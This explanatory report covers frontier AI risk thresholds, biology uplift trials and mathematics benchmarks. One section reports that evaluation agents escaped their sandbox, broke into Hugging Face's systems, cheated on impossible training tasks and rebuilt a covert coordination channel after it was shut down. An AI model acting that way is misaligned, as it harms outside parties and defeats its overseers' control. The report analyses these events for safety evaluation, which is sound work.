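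The two results came from different tests, which may help explain why they seem to conflict over hardened systems, the subject of the threshold. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, and its targets may have been harder. OpenAI's browser attack still got through the sandbox, but the failures on other targets are relevant because the threshold requires attacks on "many" systems. OpenAI describes full attacks on one browser and one operating system, and doesn't say how many systems would meet that requirement. Unlike its biology tests, its cyber tests have no numerical thresholds.

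Astra's Critical classification therefore rests on a demonstration, which is strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected systems by itself, and on a judgement that it could do the same to many others. That judgement is reasonable, especially given the range of zero-days that Irregular saw, but other experts could have waited for more successes.

The final label had a limited effect because OpenAI had already introduced several safeguards. By the time it announced that it could not rule out Critical, it had put Astra under stricter security, paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules and started monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. After the classification, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

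### Claude Opus 5.5: above CB-1, below CB-2

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same judgement it had made about Claude Opus 5 in July. The company also deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5's protections against chemical and biological misuse, which its Transparency Hub describes as "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". As with Astra in biology, this is a weaker claim than saying the model has been shown to have those capabilities.

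For Anthropic's strongest models, CB-2 is now harder to decide than CB-1. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as probably crossed because the model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts time. In its system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

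An outside assessment of the next model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic concluded that the model's strategic judgement, original ideas and technical guidance weren't good enough to replace rare specialists. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026. Expert red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss, such as confident advice that would ruin an experiment. But it doesn't produce a score that an outsider could check against a threshold, and a different panel might have judged the same conversations differently.

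The threshold's wording has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of Anthropic's policy changes, says the earlier version focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised version asks whether the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is consistent with the new wording but would have been harder to reconcile with the old.

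### Code World Model: the same tests for a coding model

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model specialised for writing code and reasoning about it. Meta still tested its chemical, biological and cyber capabilities before publishing its weights, and the results in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) show that these tests were sensible.

| Test | CWM | Three other open models | Human experts |
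|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 25.7–40.7% | 22% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2% | 33.2–48.1% | 31% |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 38.5–47.4% | 33% |
| Professional hacking challenges | 25% | 17.5–27.5% | not reported |
| Practice machines fully compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not reported |

CWM roughly matched the experts on all three biology tests, although the margins of error are between six and eight percentage points. Meta calls it a coding model, but only its purpose is specialised. An evaluator who skipped the biology tests because of that label would have missed its ability in biology.

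Even so, Meta classified the risk as "moderate" and released the model. The standard was whether CWM would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download, not whether it had reached an expert score. CWM never clearly outperformed all three comparison models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Given this standard, the decision followed fairly directly from the results.

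OpenAI's method could give a different answer. Its indicative threshold for virology troubleshooting is 31%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on Meta's version of the test, which used only the 101 questions without pictures. Under a fixed threshold like OpenAI's, that score would be a warning sign about gpt-oss-120b, but under Meta's relative standard it makes CWM look safer. A relative standard lets the least cautious developer decide how much risk everyone else may take. Google also considers what other public models can do, but only when it decides which safeguards are enough, after it has determined which level a model has reached. That order is better because it leaves a record of the ability.

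Meta made only a modest effort to elicit CWM's abilities. In the cyber tests that required action, CWM had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and only basic programming tools. Meta did not retrain it for harmful tasks because it assumed that attackers would not be experts in language models. That assumption is hard to defend for a model that anyone can download, since a single expert could retrain it and share the result. However, that expert could also retrain gpt-oss-120b, so retraining would undermine Meta's conclusion only if it helped CWM much more than the other models. Meta plans to study this in future evaluations.

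The cyber conclusion also has some direct support. Meta gave the models detailed information about ten practice machines and supplied the answer whenever they got stuck on a step. None of the four models fully broke into any of the machines. Meta's framework describes the feared ability as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. A model that fails these exercises is probably a long way from that, at least with these tools.

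### The case for classifying early

Classifying a model as dangerous before the evidence is complete makes sense if a missed danger would cost much more than a false alarm. Suppose the safeguards cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model without them costs L. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, they are worth having when

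p × L > C

If L is fifty times C, a probability above 2% is enough, so a developer who waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long.

Safeguards can have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's protections may interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Restricting cyber tools also hinders the people who repair security flaws.

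Readers also learn less about the model from a precautionary label. "High" could mean that evaluators saw the ability or only that they couldn't rule it out, and a policymaker may assume they saw it. Developers can avoid this by publishing both judgements, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities in August and September.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes setting several warning levels in advance, each with a trigger based on partial evidence. This would leave less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in. According to the post, Anthropic added protections related to both CB-1 and CB-2 for the Mythos 5 generation, even though it judged the model had not reached CB-2. The added caution is welcome, but outsiders can't predict it from the published threshold.

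### Who sets and grades the thresholds?

Self-assessment is a problem because, in the calculation above, the developer bears much of C through delays and lost sales, while most of L falls on other people. A company that counts only its own share of C and L will require a higher probability of danger before it acts than the public would.

Developers make nearly every decision in a classification. They write the threshold, choose the tests, judge the results and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership approved Astra's release based on an internal report, and the public has only a summary of it. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three High-level biology tests that Astra passed, because they may be saturated. Retiring saturated tests is good measurement practice, but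 it also means the company can change which results count.

Doubts about OpenAI grew after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in the same month the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

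The evidence doesn't suggest that developers always grade themselves leniently. OpenAI gave its flagship model its most serious cyber label, delayed the release and published Irregular's less alarming finding alongside its own. Developers also have access to unreleased models and to versions without refusals, which outsiders can test only with permission. But the public can't tell from a classification whether the company was careful, and has to rely on the company to remain careful.

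The schemes were still changing in late 2026. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less weight on a simple yes or no at each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*. That is more realistic, but it gives outsiders even less to check. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, with oversight by a board committee. Repeated reviews make classification less of a one-off event at launch, but the reviewers still answer to the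 company developing the model.

In November, OpenAI also agreed to give access to four outside groups, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments cover the models' alignment and whether safeguards work. They don't give anyone outside OpenAI the power to classify a model as High or Critical.

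A proposal from around 1 December 2026 would give each company less control over the thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want industry-wide capability thresholds, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens.

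Perplexity would be a poor basis for deciding which models are dangerous. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity measures general skill with text, so it would not cover a protein-design model or the tools that let a language model operate one.

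## Do test results predict harm outside the test?

OpenAI's biology classification of Astra relies on the inference that a model that can answer expert questions can also help a novice. For that to be true, the novice has to ask the model a good question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice by hand. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, so the questions use the right technical terms and include the details that matter. A novice whose cell cultures keep dying may not know which details to mention.

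By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Nobody knew whether such a model could help a novice do more in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised uplift trial directly measures how much AI helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment means that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

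In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

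The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't later pick the most striking result.

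The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often than people without it (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several comparisons, so it is only moderate evidence.

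### What nine completions can't show

With only nine completions, the trial can't show that AI had no effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. Their forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

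Because success rates were low, the trial had little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). If AI doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures), a 6.6% success rate would rise to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four.

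Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

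The upper limit of 2.62 is probably the most useful number for a safety decision, because it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but similar statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The limit also applies only to mid-2025 AI models used by people like the trial's participants. A trained biologist might gain more or less from the same models.

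Even a participant who completed all three tasks had not shown that they could build a virus alone. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

One explanation for the disappointing result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse, so some may have missed help the models could have given.

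Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which takes no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right fragments but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

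According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The models' mistakes clearly account for some of the failures, but correct advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

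Better advice can fix a wrong choice of fragment more easily than it can fix clumsy pipetting. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and cope better with badly written questions. The team suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but no trial has yet tested this.

### Why were the gains larger at a computer?

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The novices answered hard biology questions or did programming and design tasks at a computer, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

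| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 without a science background, 47 with science and programming skills |
| Outcome | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy on computer-based tasks |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Ratio of rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Ratio of odds 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

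Zhang and colleagues describe their result as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

The type of task probably explains most of the difference between the trials. In the computer trial, a correct answer from the model could earn a mark immediately, while in the laboratory it was only the start of several days' work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on this test, but their participants still struggled in the laboratory. Beating experts at such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will get a novice through laboratory work.

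The measured benefit of AI also depends on what the comparison group already has. On one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper the task was based on. Novices with AI scored 53.4%, and those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most.

The computer trial also has weaknesses. The ten people without a science background answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so a few unusually good or bad AI users could have shifted the results on six of the eight test sets. The researchers assigned people at random only for the programming and design tasks.

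On most of the tests, the best AI model working alone also did better than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49.2% and novices using AI scored 25.3%. The result of an uplift trial depends on the user as well as the model, so uplift can grow as people learn to use AI, even if the model stays the same.

### Trials with 2026 models

As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. The closest evidence is two uplift trials Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise.

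In the protocol trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. No participant in either group produced a complete protocol (*Section 2*), even though Mythos Preview alone scored 57.4% on virology troubleshooting, while experts scored 22.1%. In the catastrophe trial, no plan was both workable in the graders' judgement and greatly improved by the model. Graders judged documents, so the trials don't show how much the model would help someone at a laboratory bench.

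OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark closer to laboratory work, with 100 tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark could reveal whether a model misreads a failed experiment, but it doesn't measure what a person achieves with the model's help.

Laboratory trials are slow. A team of four worked for more than a year on the trial by Hong and colleagues, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Marshall and colleagues also consider uplift studies too expensive to replace tests of the models themselves. Cost seems a smaller problem than speed, since METR puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but it becomes much less useful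 for ruling out danger once models outscore the experts.

Luca Righetti, who co-authored both the trial and the METR post, suggests running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. He points out that this makes sense only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A worrying result six months after release would come too late for a model that anyone can download.

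### What did the Hugging Face break-in show?

Incidents can also show whether tests predict harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises OpenAI's account, in which the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved from system to system and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

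The break-in confirmed that the ability behind OpenAI's cyber classifications was real. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity when its agents completed a chain of attack steps against a working company, whereas the cyber ranges described earlier have no active defenders. However, a success rate can't be calculated from a single break-in, which is also weak evidence of how the agents would do against better-protected targets. OpenAI based its later decision to classify Astra as Critical on separate tests.

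The incident also exposed a gap in the usual threat model, in which a person misuses an AI system. Refusing harmful requests and banning accounts can stop a malicious customer, but they don't help when the developer's own agents attack someone during an evaluation, as happened here.

The break-in is stronger evidence of what the agents could do than of what they tend to do, because a tendency depends on how often something happens and under what conditions. The agents went far outside their permitted limits when doing so could help with an evaluation, but that doesn't show they would attack anyone during ordinary office work. Their aim is also disputed, because METR's August investigation concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to figure out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

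According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training impossible tasks weeks before the attack, and the models cheated, using shared infrastructure to coordinate. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. OpenAI could have learned from a capability score that its agents were able to break into a company, but it was the earlier cheating that gave it reason to expect they might try.

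Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 from its tests. Separately, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain how models behave.

### Should evaluators measure only the added risk?

CSIS recommends measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what an attacker could already do with existing tools. The approach resembles guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Evaluators name the attacker, list what that attacker already has and identify the obstacle that the model would reduce. A state laboratory, for example, has staff, equipment and materials that a novice lacks, so the same model can add very different amounts of risk for each.

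This is a sound way to study misuse, and uplift trials already follow it by giving the comparison group internet access. But marginal risk also depends on how many people might attempt an attack. If N people of a certain type would try, and the model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the expected number of additional successful attacks is

N × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000 for each of 1,000 novices, and from 5% to 7% for each of ten trained biologists. The novices' chances quadruple, but this adds only 0.03 expected attacks, while the biologists' increase adds 0.2. Here, a trial with novices would miss most of the added risk. A small effect on novices is therefore compatible with Anthropic's concern that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. METR expects trials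 with expert teams to be much harder, partly because success is harder to define when the work is new.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. If the baseline includes last month's AI models, each new model may add little to it. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth would together multiply it by about 2.6, though no single release would look alarming. Meta's comparison of Code World Model with other downloadable models has this weakness. Evaluators can avoid it by reporting two comparisons, one with the tools available now and one with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

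Marginal risk is harder to apply to a system's own actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not helping a human attacker, and the break-in would not have happened without them. All of it therefore counts as added risk, which a comparison with existing hacking tools would miss. For harm of this kind, evaluators need to estimate how often agents exceed their limits and how much damage they could do before someone stops them.

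## Which mathematics tasks show a contribution to research?

The novices in the laboratory trial attempted tasks that experts already know how to do, whereas research means finding out what nobody knows yet. Mathematics is a good field for testing whether AI systems can do research, because people have tried the systems on hundreds of unsolved problems and a computer can sometimes check the results. But "solved" can mean anything from getting the right number on a hard exam question to settling a conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades.

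Four tests help to tell these achievements apart:

- Correctness: the argument is valid and answers the question that people meant to ask.
- Novelty: nobody had already published the result, or something that immediately implies it.
- Autonomy: the system found the mathematical ideas without human help.
- Significance: specialists in the area care about the result.

A result can pass some of these tests and fail others. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that benchmark scores and research claims are different achievements rather than successive levels on one scale.

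### Hard questions with known answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 350 problems from the research group Epoch AI. The hardest fifty, called Tier 4, are at research level. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, each problem has a short final answer, typically a number, and a model gets credit if its answer matches. The problems were new when the benchmark came out, and only twelve are public. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the statements and solutions of thirty Tier 4 problems.

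Grading only the final answer is quick and objective, but it ignores the reasoning. Epoch AI also gave Deep Think an Olympiad problem about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters, where the task is to find how many attempts the snail needs to be sure of crossing. The answer is 3. Deep Think gave that answer in four of ten tries, each time with completely incorrect reasoning. Grading only the final answers would have given it a score of 40%.

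Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to test creativity as well as knowledge, but isn't sure how well it does so. The people who wrote the easier problems rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one required. Models did worse on problems that needed more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24), but the correlation with creativity was weaker (−0.09). One possible explanation is that a model doesn't have to invent a formula it has already learned. In 2025, Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem that no other developer's model had solved, and the person who wrote the problem said the model had taken exactly the approach he had in mind.

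Deep Think's score of 10% on Tier 4 was a record at the time. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the strongest systems. Astra can evidently do very difficult mathematics when given a question with a definite answer. But success on Tier 4 can't show novelty, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

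### Unpublished lemmas from current research

The First Proof project tests AI systems on lemmas, which are smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. Its contributors take the lemmas from their own current research and keep the proofs unpublished until the test is over, so a system can't find them online. The organisers know that each lemma has a fairly short proof. They count a question as answered only if the AI got no human help with the mathematical ideas or with isolating the core of the problem.

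Eleven mathematicians released the first ten lemmas in February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced about five solutions that experts judged correct. Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, produced six solutions that a majority of assessors accepted.

For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each. They also judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions as a journal would. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, but this combines the results of all four systems, so the best single system may have solved fewer.

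First Proof is a better test of research than FrontierMath because the referees read the whole argument. But it has only ten problems, so each is worth ten percentage points, and it is expensive because people have to grade every new system by hand. The contributors have also already done an important part of the research by finding statements that are true, useful and provable. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

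### What happened with 700 "open" problems?

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran the AI system Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and includes an AI verifier that checks them. Human mathematicians then examined the responses that the verifier marked as potentially correct.

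| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked "open" | 700 |
| Responses that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Feng and colleagues say they "address" 13 problems. In five cases, Aletheia found an already published solution. In four others, it worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one. The remaining four solutions seem to be new. The first version of the paper counted five new solutions and eight from the literature, but the revision of 5 February 2026 moved Erdős-935 to the literature group because an earlier solution had been found. Before the team's final literature search, as many as nine solutions had seemed new.

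A success rate of 1.9%, or 13 out of 700, would mean very little. It is too high as a measure of new mathematics, because other people had already solved nine of the 13 problems. It could be too low as a measure of correct answers, because people examined only the 212 responses that passed the verifier, and nobody knows how many of the other 488 were correct. The 700 problems also vary widely in difficulty, some had flawed wording, and an unknown number had published solutions.

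Of the 200 Aletheia responses that people graded, 6.5% correctly answered the intended problem and 2% were apparently new. A mathematician using Aletheia could expect to read about 15 plausible responses for each correct answer to the intended problem.

A correct solution must answer the intended question, and 50 valid proofs did not. Many technical terms have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia often picked one that made the problem trivial. In Erdős-75, the website had copied the problem accurately, but Erdős himself had worded it wrongly.

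Checking novelty took longer than checking the proofs. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Erdős-1089, though its authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Erdős-397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team-selection test. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without recognising or citing the source. Other collections of open problems have similar trouble. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped a group-theory question whose answer was already in the literature, and reclassified four other problems that people or AI systems resolved in 2026.

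The four new solutions are modest. Two settle only one part of a longer problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues think that none of the four would justify a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises. The best is Erdős-1051, which they call "slightly non-trivial". Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Deep Think to generalise it, which led to a research paper.

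### A formally checked solution to a minor problem

In January 2026, another team used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, to get a computer-checked proof of an Erdős problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

The problem is to determine how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof shows that, for any chosen multiple of log n, the gap is roughly that size in infinitely many cases. It relies on a theorem that a prime p divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, if m = 3 and p = 2, adding 11 to 11 in binary produces two carries, and the number of choices is 20,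 which 2 divides exactly twice. The AI's argument shows that some values of m produce enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

Lean checked this proof, so it is almost certainly correct. The two AI systems also worked with a good deal of autonomy, although Kevin Barreto chose the problem and operated them. The proof's novelty is more doubtful, because its strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who soon extended his own methods to get similar results. Terence Tao also noticed that the same argument allows a much larger gap than the proof established. Liu counts the problem among the open but minor ones that were solved with known methods.

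### Open problems under a fixed budget

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because the problems differ widely in difficulty and importance. An earlier proof-search agent, for example, resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom regard as unambiguously resolved.

Their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, uses problems that Bloom selected in advance from the 652 still open. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and chose only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Three of the conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and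 each value has its own conjecture. Proving any one of them would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three to a system's score.

Open problems have no answer key. Some other benchmarks therefore use problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. This excludes most research mathematics, which calls for general proofs, and a problem is unsolvable if no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in its benchmark of this type are unsolvable.

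FrontierMath Erdős asks for proofs and grades them as follows:

1. Each conjecture has a fixed statement in Lean. Fifty statements come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.
2. The AI works without internet access, but it has Lean, algebra software and a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.
3. It submits a proof of either the conjecture or its negation.
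4. A separate program confirms that the submission proves exactly the stored statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms and is valid at every step.

The last step prevents cheating, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. As with AlphaProof, however, the Lean statement could be a bad translation of the original problem. *Formal Conjectures* reduces this risk by including easier versions of its problems. If someone disproves an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

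In the main test, each model had one attempt per conjecture and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours, whichever came first. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the main test, Astra resolved five conjectures.

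| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 3% score is the one to use for comparing Astra with the other four models, because they had no extra attempts. The five resolutions are better evidence of what Astra can do with more money, though the returns fell quickly. The main test cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per resolution, while all the attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per resolution. Bad luck doesn't explain most of Astra's failures, since it made 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never resolved.

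The exact score depends on the budget. Astra first disproved #1 during the main test, because the software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices and let it spend more than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the error and excluded the result. With a limit of $405, the score would have been three out of 68.

The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability. A system can have a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, especially if it first has to recreate standard results that Lean's library lacks.

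The solution to Problem #1 is a good example of a result that specialists value. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of size n is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. The proof in its current form doesn't establish how large n must be.

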